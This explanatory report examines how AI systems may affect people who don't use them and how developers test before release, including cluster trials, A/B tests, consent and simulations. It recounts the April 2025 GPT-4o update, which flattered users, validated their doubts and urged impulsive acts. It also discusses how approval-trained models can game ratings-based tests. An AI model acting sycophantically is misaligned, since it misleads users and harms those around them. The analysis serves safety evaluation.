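Each of the first two rows takes one group of colleagues and compares engineers who had past users of the tool in that group with engineers who had none. Code-review peers are people who regularly check each other's code. The percentages are differences in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of engineers with no past users in the group tried the tool in a given week, odds 54% higher would mean about 3% did, and odds 216% higher would mean about 6%.

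Engineers may have copied their colleagues, but the same pattern can arise without any influence, because people tend to work with others like themselves (homophily). Suppose that some engineers are enthusiasts, who have a 10% chance of trying the tool in any week, that everyone else has a 2% chance, and that colleagues don't affect either chance. Because enthusiasts tend to review each other's code, they make up half of the engineers whose peers already use the tool, but only a quarter of those whose peers don't. In the first group, 6% try the tool that week, compared with 4% in the second. The odds of trying it are therefore 53% higher in the first group, almost exactly the increase that Microsoft found among code-review peers.

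The fact that colleagues used the tool first doesn't show that they influenced the engineers who tried it later. Among people who would all have tried it eventually, some will happen to go first. Engineers may also share circumstances that encourage them to try it, such as a project that suits the tool, a training session or an instruction from a manager.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues reduced these problems by comparing engineers within the same week and broad division. They also adjusted for seniority, years at Microsoft, recent coding activity and earlier use of Copilot in other programs. These adjustments remove the effect of enthusiasm only to the extent that the records capture it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from similarity, so their statement that first use "spread primarily through social networks" goes further than the evidence.

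The increase in odds was largest for people under the same manager's manager, not for those who regularly reviewed the engineer's code. One might expect the reverse if engineers mainly learned from watching each other work. A shared announcement or priority could produce this result, because it would reach the whole department. This is not conclusive, because departments can be larger than groups of code reviewers, so a quarter of a department may be more people using the tool.

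In the earlier Copilot trial, a lottery decided many of the licences, which makes similarity between coworkers a less likely explanation for any difference in use. Among workers who had a licence, those with more licensed coworkers used Copilot only slightly more. Having all coworkers licensed rather than none was associated with use in an additional 3 to 6% of weeks, compared with an average of 41%. This small difference could mean that similarity explains much of the larger association with the coding agent, or that seeing a colleague use a tool matters much more than the colleague having a licence.

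An experiment could settle this by giving a random group of engineers early access and then observing whether their colleagues were more likely to take up the tool once everyone could. Because the group was chosen at random, those colleagues would start out no more enthusiastic, on average, than other engineers' colleagues. Centola's health-forum experiment removed the effect of similarity in much the same way, by assigning contacts at random.

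If engineers do copy each other's use of a tool, any harmful effects it has would reach more people than the developer gave it to. Adopting a tool is not itself a harm, and the study estimates that early users of the coding agents merged 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise.

### Students who no longer ask each other

Some people who had never used AI describe being affected by it. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help from other students now often came through AI.

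One student had never used AI tools herself, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another said that when friends asked her a question, she put it to ChatGPT and passed on the answer, and they thanked her for help she felt she hadn't given. A first-year student said that anyone who admitted to struggling would probably be told to "just ChatGPT that instead". A daily user found help from friends more comforting, but said that he and his friends usually no longer asked each other for help when ChatGPT could solve the problem.

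Several students described a change in what people in their courses expect of each other, as well as in their own habits. An individually randomized trial would have difficulty detecting the change in expectations, because a student who gave up ChatGPT would still have friends who might reply with its answers. Trials in which people quit social media alone have the same problem.

Interviews with 17 volunteers can't show how common this is or prove that AI caused it. The researchers asked the students directly whether AI had changed their social lives, which may have prompted them to blame it. More senior students noticed the change most often, but they may also have been comparing their first year with busier later years. One of them returned after two years away to what she called a "culture shock". A gradual change in her own habits is therefore a less likely explanation, but she is only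 one person.

The interviews are more persuasive alongside the scenario experiment by Chow and colleagues, which shows that using AI can reduce people's intention to ask for help. The students describe real requests, which the experiment didn't measure, but their accounts can't isolate the cause. Both sources are consistent with AI reducing everyday help between people, though neither shows how much people lose when others stop asking them for help.

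### Which routes of influence have causal support

The evidence differs between the ways in which AI could affect people who don't use it:

| Route | Support from random assignment | Support from records or interviews | Looked for but not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users treat others differently | Less willingness to repair conflicts (Cheng and colleagues) and to ask colleagues for help (Chow and colleagues) | Fewer questions between students (Hou and colleagues) | More blame for the other person, or less time with others (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
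| Users pass on what the AI wrote | None in these studies | Friends sending ChatGPT's answers (Hou and colleagues) | – |
| Other people copy the user | None in these studies | Engineers whose colleagues used a coding agent (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | – |
| A group's norms change | Bots and driving aids in games (Christakis) | Students who expect to be sent to ChatGPT (Hou and colleagues) | Larger effects in teams with more licences (Dillon and colleagues) |

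The first route has the best causal evidence, but most of it concerns intentions. None of the chatbot or Copilot trials ran an ego-network test, which compares people close to a treated user with people close to a control user. Vaid's experiment with AI agents went further on copying than these studies of people, because it randomly assigned what an agent saw its teammates do and then measured whether the agent did the same.

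The null results provide only limited reassurance. Three weeks is a short time for friendships to change, and most teams in the Copilot trial had few licences. The two results from Ibrahim and colleagues compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, so they don't show how using either chatbot, rather than none, affects the people around a user.

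## Documents and case reports: how AI developers test before release

Most of these trials studied AI systems that were already on the market. Developers' own documents are the main source on how they test before a release, and most of those discussed here come from OpenAI. Other companies may test differently.

### OpenAI's checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time:

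| Check | What OpenAI examined |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | The model's answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality |
| Spot checks | The impressions of in-house experts who spent time talking to the model |
| Safety evaluations | Answers to dangerous requests and to questions about suicide or health, with red teaming for the most advanced models |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use |

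Only the A/B test studied ordinary users, and OpenAI ran it when it already believed the model was an improvement. All of the test's measures came from people using ChatGPT. If the model's advice led a user to send a partner a colder message, none of these measures would record how the partner felt.

OpenAI does not say how many users these tests included, how long they lasted, or whether it randomly assigned users or individual conversations. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for false claims and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

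### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

In one of the changes, OpenAI added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

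The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested users liked the new model. None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process tracked it. The company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process either.

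OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease about the update. It launched the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

For two days, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

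OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and give spot checks more weight. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice problems, but they are unlikely to be typical users, and their feedback cannot replace a comparison with a control group.

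### Why the test missed the problem

OpenAI says its A/B tests did not measure the right things. Nothing it has published suggests that interference between users was to blame. The fault appeared in the answers that treated users received, so an individually randomized test could have found it if OpenAI had graded a sample of those answers for sycophancy. A test that assigned whole groups of friends to one version but counted the same thumbs-up ratings would probably have favoured the update too.

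The ratings were also a poor check on this model. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then judged it partly by the same kind of data. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good.

The problem became clear soon after launch, but that is not evidence of interference either. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 has a reaction bad enough to report. In a test with 10,000 users, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports anything. A launch to 300 million users would produce about 3,000 reports, even if users did not affect each other.

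In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable chatbots made people less willing to apologize. Grading a chatbot's answers can show that it is too agreeable, but even a better measure of sycophancy would leave out its effects on other people, such as those who never get an apology.

### Testing in 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI had begun to forecast how a new model would behave by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method:

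1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write one instead.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count the familiar kinds.
4. After the release, repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the forecasts with what happened after several releases. In 13 comparable cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so 7 times. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times more common than predicted.

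The method can find a reply that encourages someone in a quarrel, but it cannot show how the quarrel ends, because it simulates only one reply and takes the user's messages from a conversation with an older model. The main experiments also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, so they missed some of the use in which colleagues are most likely to affect each other.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a public report on a model's safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests, attempts to get around its safeguards, and malicious instructions hidden in outside content. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Before staff could use the model widely as a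 coding agent, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use, and the company continues to monitor it after release.

The tests for users under 18 come closer to measuring social effects because they cover emotional reliance. OpenAI also trained the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. But these tests grade the model's replies to deliberately difficult examples, so they cannot show whether teenagers who use the model see less of their friends.

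OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited number of organizations, with plans to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give only vetted users access to their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Early access of this kind can give whole workplaces a model at once, as a cluster experiment does. But if the developer chooses which organizations go first, they may differ from the rest in many ways. A few days is also too short for most effects between colleagues to appear.

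Developers may also run tests without announcing them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on 2 November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测*, that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had noticed a model they had not selected. Their usage records showed about 19.8% of requests going to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Users took this for an A/B test, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

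If OpenAI was assigning each request at random, the same person was using both models. This design can compare the quality of answers but cannot measure lasting effects on people, because nobody belongs to only one group. The figure could also mean that OpenAI had switched these accounts to the new model partway through the period the records cover.

New features can also create ties between users. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced that people could share scheduled tasks, which the recipient can copy and adapt. ChatGPT could also respond to new messages in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The announcement lists which subscribers get these features but doesn't describe how OpenAI tested them. If a test of sharing randomized individual users, treated users would often send tasks to control users, so the feature would affect both groups.

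### Statsig and the pull of user retention

OpenAI has the tools to run many more experiments than it describes. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and switches features on for chosen users. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, would head product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI was already a customer and said the software had "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

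According to OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Product Manager, Statsig*, teams working on ChatGPT, Codex, model measurement, subscriptions and monetization rely on Statsig to introduce features safely, measure their effects and make product decisions. The advertisement does not state whether the software can assign groups of users together, but a job advertisement would be unlikely to include that detail.

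Frequent A/B testing could gradually make models better at keeping users than at helping them, even if nobody at the company intends it. It is easier to measure whether people come back than whether a conversation helped them. If a developer launches only the updates that raise retention, some of those updates will do so in unhelpful ways. The model might agree too readily, end every answer by suggesting another question, or encourage users to become attached to it.

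A single test has little effect on a model's agreeableness because it only decides whether one update launches, but the risk grows with the number of tests. Suppose that updates change agreeableness at random, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that these changes have a correlation of 0.3 with changes in retention. If the developer launches only updates that raise retention, each launch adds about 0.24 units of agreeableness on average. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. After five launches, the expected increase would be 1.2 units, less than the random variation of about 2.2 units. After 100 launches, the expected increase would be 24 units, and the random variation only about 10.

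There is little direct evidence that this has happened. OpenAI lists patterns of use among its A/B test measures but does not say how much weight it gives them, and in explaining the GPT-4o decision it emphasizes that users liked the model. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an agreeable chatbot, which gives the argument some support.

Interference would make this kind of selection more harmful. If a chatbot takes up evenings that people would have spent with friends, the test records the additional use but not what the friends lose. Over many tests, the developer would tend to keep changes that harm people it does not measure.

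### What trial researchers recommend

Some developers also use human uplift studies, which measure how far access to AI changes what people can do, for instance in biology or cybersecurity. Paskov and colleagues, in a project based at the research institute RAND, interviewed researchers about such studies. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants, and the median was 110.

Paskov and colleagues identify nine challenges, including interference, choosing a suitable control condition, and dealing with models that change during a study. They consider interference a familiar problem in randomized trials, but they think the standard remedies are inadequate when the treatment is a language model.

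The interviewed researchers mostly suggested ways to prevent interference. Those running a study can monitor whether control participants use AI and exclude those who do, or offer an amnesty so that they admit it. They can also block websites, hand out restricted laptops, schedule the two groups at different times, or recruit people who are unlikely to meet. These methods don't measure how one participant affects another.

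Keeping participants apart makes sense in a study of misuse that asks what one person could do with the system. It is less useful for predicting the effects of a launch, after which users will be free to interact. Similarly, one interviewee said that studies often show how well people use AI now, while a decision about safety may depend on how well they will use it a few years after the launch. People will presumably learn some of that skill from each other.

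Another interviewee saw phased rollouts as an underused opportunity for experiments. Companies often cannot give everyone a new system at once, so an experiment would add little cost if they worked with academics. Paskov and colleagues add that the order of access should depend on practical limits, such as server capacity or geography, not on users' individual characteristics. Early access for vetted users does not meet this condition, but a rollout by region could. A regional rollout would also give access at the same time to many people who know each other.

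These interviews provide little information about what happens inside AI companies. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part. Only one participant worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. They attribute this shortage to limits on what company staff may disclose.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in 2026, recommends cluster randomization to address interference, with the unit of assignment chosen according to how participants influence each other. If members of the same team get separate assignments, the paper warns, an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

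However, this advice appears in the general discussion and a list of threats. None of the 33 numbered guidelines, which researchers can use as a checklist, covers when to assign whole groups. The closest are about monitoring AI use in the control group and reporting the intracluster correlation if a study has clusters.

The guidelines also include a standard sentence for reporting a result, with blanks for the population, the type of AI access, the estimated change, the comparison and the study period. It has no blank for how many of the people around a participant had the system. In the earlier example with pairs of friends, the direct effect of 2 points and the launch effect of 3 points would both fit the sentence, so a reader might not know which one the study measured.

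Studies that follow the guidelines would need many more participants than the median of 110. The guidelines recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims and suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At that threshold, a study needs about 590 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 if people are assigned individually. If whole teams of 20 are assigned together and the intracluster correlation is 0.05, it needs about 1,160 people in 58 teams.

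### What laws and safety frameworks ask for

Some laws now require developers to test their most advanced models or to publish the results. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Many developers have also adopted safety frameworks, which commit them to limits that depend on test results. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of these frameworks and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such tests check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

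Neither description includes a duty to measure effects that pass between people. But both are brief summaries, so the laws, the code or the frameworks may still contain one.

A general duty to evaluate a model would leave the choice of test open. Paskov and colleagues object that the methods behind these rules mostly compare AI systems with each other and often fail to measure effects on users and society. McCaslin and colleagues write that developers' reports frequently omit basic details of their methods. They propose a standard under which developers would report, among other things, the exact model version, the number of test questions and the results that would indicate a danger. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, so its checklist has no item on how a developer assigned people in a user test.

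The frameworks can change quickly. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for severe risks. GPT-6 Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Such thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model could stay below all of them and still harm many people slightly by affecting how users treat each other.

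## Could AI developers use these designs before a broad release?

OpenAI has employed at least one data scientist with experience in measuring influence between users. Cunningham, who has worked at Meta, Twitter and OpenAI, lists network effects in a CV among the issues covered in those jobs. The CV also lists methods, including cluster experiments, country tests and comparisons between tests before and after a launch, but doesn't link them to particular companies. To use such methods before a broad release, a developer has to control who gets the system and find groups of people who mostly influence each other. This is much easier for some products than others.

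### Designs for different products

| Product | Best available design | Effects it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace tools | Assign whole companies | Effects on clients, families and competing firms |
| Tools for schools | Assign whole schools, and treat only part of the pupils in some | Changes made by exam boards and universities |
| Group chats and shared feeds | Assign clusters of connected users, with an individual test alongside | Influence outside the app |
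| General chatbots | Follow some users' friends and relatives, then launch by region | Effects further away in the network, and national changes |
| Downloadable models | Test a hosted version in whole organizations first | Modified versions and use that nobody records |

Workplace tools are the easiest case because a company buys the tool and the contract already determines who gets it. The Copilot trial covered 66 firms but gave licences to individual workers. Suppose a developer instead gave a tool to 100 workers at each of 33 firms and followed 100 workers at each of 33 firms without it. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the test could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.17 standard deviations. It could find a moderate change in how colleagues get on, but not a rare harm. If firms with the tool took business from firms without it, the test would also overstate the benefit,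 as in the job applicant example.

Trials in schools can be quick. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes one in Sierra Leone that tested AI-guided learning with over 1,700 mathematics pupils. After eight weeks, the gain was 0.26 standard deviations. Friendships and homework rules, however, may take a full school year to change.

Researchers can also find pupils who have never used the product more easily for a trial of an unreleased AI system than for one of social media, although many pupils will have used another chatbot. In the ideal trial of social media that Felton describes, researchers would encourage whole schools of pupils who had never used it to stay off it, and follow them for years, but few such schools are left.

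Developers can see some of the ties between users in their own records of group chats. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes conversations that users can open to others by sharing a link with up to 20 people. The model used for each reply depends partly on the subscription of the person ChatGPT is answering. If a test assigned models to individuals in the same way, everyone in a chat, including users in the control group, would immediately see answers from both models. The developer would have to assign whole chats or, because people belong to several, clusters of users whose chats overlap. A completely new feature has no existing chats to build clusters from, so the first test needs other groups, such as regions.

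The developer of a general chatbot sees far fewer ties between its users. OpenAI lets users upload their contacts' phone numbers to find people they know who also use its services, but this is optional. Address books also include plumbers and former colleagues, and they don't show whom a user confides in or quarrels with. Recruiting users together with their friends and relatives, as in the companion chatbot example, gives better information about fewer people. The developer could then use a regional launch to study influence that spreads beyond these groups.

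These designs are hardest to use with downloadable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy, change and run it. The developer can no longer keep a control group from using it, or withdraw it if a harm appears. A useful test therefore has to happen before the weights are published, with the developer running the model on its own servers for some companies or schools. The result would apply only to the model as tested. Someone could later remove its safeguards or turn it into a companion app without the developer knowing.

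### How many users a test of a rare harm needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The estimate is based on users' messages, not on diagnoses. OpenAI warns that its detection method produces false positives and that the estimate may change. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

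Suppose a new version raised this rate by 20%, from 0.07% to 0.084%. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. In a population of that size, the increase would mean 112,000 more people with such signs each week. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an individually randomized test needs this many users in each arm:

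n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, and the result is about 615,000. Multiplying it by the design effect gives the number for clusters of 1,000 people:

| Assignment | Intracluster correlation | Users per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | – | 615,000 | – |
| Clusters of 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.2 million | about 1,230 |
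| Clusters of 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.8 million | about 6,760 |

The largest of these tests would involve 13.5 million people across both arms, or 1.7% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. A developer with five million users would have too few to run it.

However, a correlation of 0.01 is high for such a rare harm. It would mean that the standard deviation of the rate between clusters was 0.26 percentage points, almost four times the average rate. Even a correlation of 0.001 implies a standard deviation slightly larger than the average rate. Cases would be that concentrated only if the harm spread within clusters or if vulnerable people were heavily grouped. If the standard deviation were 30% of the average rate, clustering would increase the number of users needed by only about 6%. A developer could estimate the correlation from existing records before choosing a design.

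People in the same group can be far more alike in common behaviours. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, report a within-village correlation of 0.65 for vaccination in a trial in rural Ghana. A developer therefore can't use the correlation for one outcome as the estimate for another.

Influence between users can also make a cluster test easier by increasing the effect it measures. If the new version raised the rate by 20% through people's own use but by 40% after a full launch, and all the influence stayed inside clusters, the test would need about 340,000 users per arm at a within-cluster correlation of 0.001. This is fewer than an individually randomized test would need to detect the 20% increase.

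False positives increase the number of users a test needs. If half of the flagged users were false positives, and the new version did not change their number, a 20% rise in real cases would raise the number of flagged users by only 10%. The individually randomized test would then need about 2.4 million users per arm.

The developer can expose fewer people to the new version by making the control group larger. With ten control users for every treated one, about 364,000 people would have to receive the new version in the individually randomized test, instead of 615,000.

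All of these numbers apply only if the developer can count the harm automatically in users' conversations. If a user's delusions frighten a partner who doesn't use ChatGPT, that count misses the harm to the partner. A developer can't realistically survey a million partners, so a test before release has little chance of detecting rare harms to people who don't use the system. It can detect common ones, such as loneliness or quarrels, with a few thousand people.

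### Practical obstacles and possible answers

A developer without data on the ties between users can still use some of these designs. Chandrasekhar and Jackson point out that network data are expensive to collect, that privacy concerns and survey fatigue limit what people report, and that researchers may not know which relationships matter. A developer that assigns whole companies, schools or regions to test conditions doesn't need these data, but it does need many groups that are largely separate. Chandrasekhar and Jackson give the extreme case of a single network in which telling anyone a piece of news informs nearly everyone, so the network provides only one observation however many people it contains.

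Control users may also turn to rival AI systems. CGD warns that many trials may compare the AI that researchers provide with AI that the control group adopts on its own. For a developer deciding whether to release another chatbot, this is partly the right comparison, because rivals will still be available after the release. If control users would suffer the same harm from a rival's product, the release adds less harm.

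But every developer in the market could reason this way. Suppose five similar companion chatbots together make 10% of their users lonelier, and people who can't get one use another. Each developer's test would find an effect near zero. To measure the combined harm, researchers would need groups with no companion chatbot at all, which no single developer can arrange. Schools that block all such chatbots could provide some of those groups, at least during school hours.

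Developers may also replace a model before its slow effects appear. According to CGD, planned trials of AI last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. A developer could test an update policy instead of a single model, giving some schools each new version immediately and keeping others one version behind. This would show whether newer versions do more harm, but not which version or feature was responsible.

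A developer could also study a property that many models share. If a long trial showed that agreeable chatbots damage friendships, the developer could take a day to check each later model for agreeableness with a fixed set of questions. This shortcut works only if agreeableness has similar effects in every model.

Commercial pressure makes long tests unattractive to developers. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a *New York Times* report by Kashmir Hill on OpenAI. According to Hill, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal may not want to wait a year for results about friendships.

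Some tests would cost little, though, such as randomizing the order of a staged release. Withholding a feature from 1% of a market for six months loses roughly 1% of what the feature would earn in that market during that time, or somewhat more if people want it mainly because their friends have it. Getting a company to act on a bad result is probably harder. Harm to people who don't use the product may never affect the company's revenue, so an outside requirement might be necessary.

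Finally, some harms appear only when a whole society has adopted a technology. Felton notes that a trial would need a large part of a country's population to quit social media to capture how institutions adapt to it. Similarly, a national exam board will not redesign its exams if only one city has a new chatbot. Felton adds that cluster trials may come close to measuring the full effect if institutional changes matter much less than peer influence. A test before release cannot check that condition, so someone would have to keep measuring after the launch.

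### Consent and privacy

A developer can ask users to agree to a test, but a test of spillover measures effects on other people, who may not have agreed to it. For example, if a woman agrees to try a new chatbot and using it leads to quarrels with her husband, the test has affected him without his consent.

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before those systems go on the market. The developer must submit a plan to the authorities for approval, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants must give informed consent before taking part (*Article 61*), except in some law enforcement tests. They can leave at any time and have their data deleted. The Act defines a test subject as someone who participates, so the consent rule does not extend to participants' friends and relatives.

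Other parts of Article 60 may give those people some protection. The developer must report serious incidents, including those the system causes indirectly, and is liable for damage caused during the test. But these rules cover only listed high-risk uses, so they don't apply to every chatbot update.

Individual consent also changes what a group test measures. If only 60% of the pupils in each treated school agree to use a chatbot, the developer learns what happens when 60% of pupils use it, not what happens after a full launch. A head teacher could agree on behalf of everyone, but then pupils would have less choice. An employer's agreement is an even weaker substitute for individual consent, because an employer may profit from a tool that makes work worse for the staff.

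A full launch also affects people who never agreed to it, and many more of them than a test does. This is a good reason to test first, but it doesn't justify every test. If the new version in the earlier calculation raised the rate of psychosis or mania by 20%, giving it to 6.8 million people would add about 950 cases with such signs each week. A developer with good reason to expect that result should change the system instead of measuring the harm.

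For smaller tests, the developer can at least ask users' contacts for permission before collecting data about them. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, users can already name someone whom ChatGPT may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide, but that person must first accept an invitation. Researchers could invite friends and relatives to a study in the same way. The chatbot could still affect those who decline, and people on bad terms with a user may be the least likely to accept.

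Using existing contact data would avoid the invitations but create a privacy problem. When someone uploads their contacts, OpenAI may keep coded phone numbers of people who have no account, linked to the user who uploaded them. Matching works only if the same number always produces the same code, so the data could also show which users have a contact in common. That would help a developer build clusters or find separate ego networks. But OpenAI says it processes these numbers to provide its services and help users find and connect with people they know, so a study of social harm would be a new purpose. People without accounts may not know that the company has their number. A regional launch would avoid this problem because it doesn't require contact data.

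### Whether a test on millions is still "before release"

A test that gives a new system to 6.8 million people may not legally count as a release. Under *California SB 53* (2025), giving outsiders access to an advanced model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law sets no maximum number of people. A large A/B test on paying customers serves both research and business, so it is unclear whether it would count as deployment. The EU also treats an approved real-world test of a high-risk system as separate from a market release, but limits the test to six months, with a possible six-month extension.

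SB 53 would not require a developer to run such a test either. Its mandatory risk assessments concern catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Many small harms that pass between users do not meet this definition.

For safety, the developer must still be able to decide against the launch. It should set out beforehand which results would stop the release, and it must be able to withdraw the system. The stopping rule also has to account for repeated checks. As Trencséni notes, a team that looks at the results every day and stops the test at the first statistically significant one will get too many false positives. Even a prompt withdrawal may not undo every effect of the system. For example, colleagues who have stopped asking each other for help may not start again once the tool is gone.

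Launching in a few regions first limits how many people are exposed, and it keeps most people's ties within either the regions that have the feature or those that don't, which makes the two easier to compare. OpenAI began piloting group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025. On 20 November, it said that early feedback had been positive and that it would extend the feature to all logged-in users worldwide over the coming days. A week is long enough to find bugs and learn whether people like a feature, but too short to see friendships change. OpenAI does not mention choosing the regions at random or comparing them with others.

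The main statistical weakness of regional launches is the small number of regions, however many people live in them. Suppose a developer randomly picks two of four cities for a launch. There are six possible pairs, so even if the system had no effect, the two launch cities would have the most harm one time in six. With four of eight cities, there are 70 possible choices, so the equivalent result would occur by chance one time in 70 and would be much stronger evidence. Comparing each city with its own past would improve precision further.

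In a long-term holdout, the developer launches the system but keeps a small group of users on the old version for months or years. If the developer chooses those users individually, the comparison has the same bias as the original A/B test. In the posting example, the estimated effect would again be 5 posts instead of 10.

Comparing such a holdout with the test before launch can still be informative. For the pairs of friends whose risk rises by an additional point if both use the chatbot, the difference in risk between users and non-users is 2.01 points when 1% of people have it and 2.99 points when 99% do. Developers could infer from this change that the friends' use interacts. If the friends' influences simply added up, the difference would be the same in both cases, and the comparison would not detect them.

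Holding out whole towns, schools or companies avoids this bias and gives slow effects time to appear, but most people already have the system by then. A developer could combine the two approaches by launching first in randomly chosen regions, then holding out a few of the remaining regions when it expands. It could stop the launch if the early comparison showed harm, or reverse it if the later comparison did. People in the held-out regions might still use a rival's product, and local effects would be easier to detect than national ones.

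### Simulated populations

Tests with simulated users would expose no one to harm. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues explain in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) that live tests of conversational systems are expensive and expose real people to unvalidated systems. Researchers therefore increasingly use language models to play the users.

Some simulations also let these users influence each other. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes one at the University of Amsterdam in which GPT-4o played every user of a social network. The researchers tried six ways of making the network less polarized, such as showing posts in chronological order or hiding follower counts. None worked well, and some made the problem worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions other simulations of how inflammatory messages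 spread and how a society responds to a hurricane. The survey recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and run preliminary tests, not to replace field experiments.

Simulations sometimes predict the direction of an effect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, some on individuals and some on groups. The simulated effects went in the same direction as the real ones, but their size could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulations can help researchers choose which treatments to test on human groups.

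The size of an effect is much harder to predict. In a Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised COVID-19 vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whom Batistoni and colleagues set aside for comparison. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers instead trained the models on a fifth of the trial's participants, the models predicted vaccination rates accurately but predicted an effect of only 1.6 to 2.8 points, mostly reproducing the small effect in their training sample. Across the study's two trials, the models' errors could not be distinguished from those of predicting no effect.

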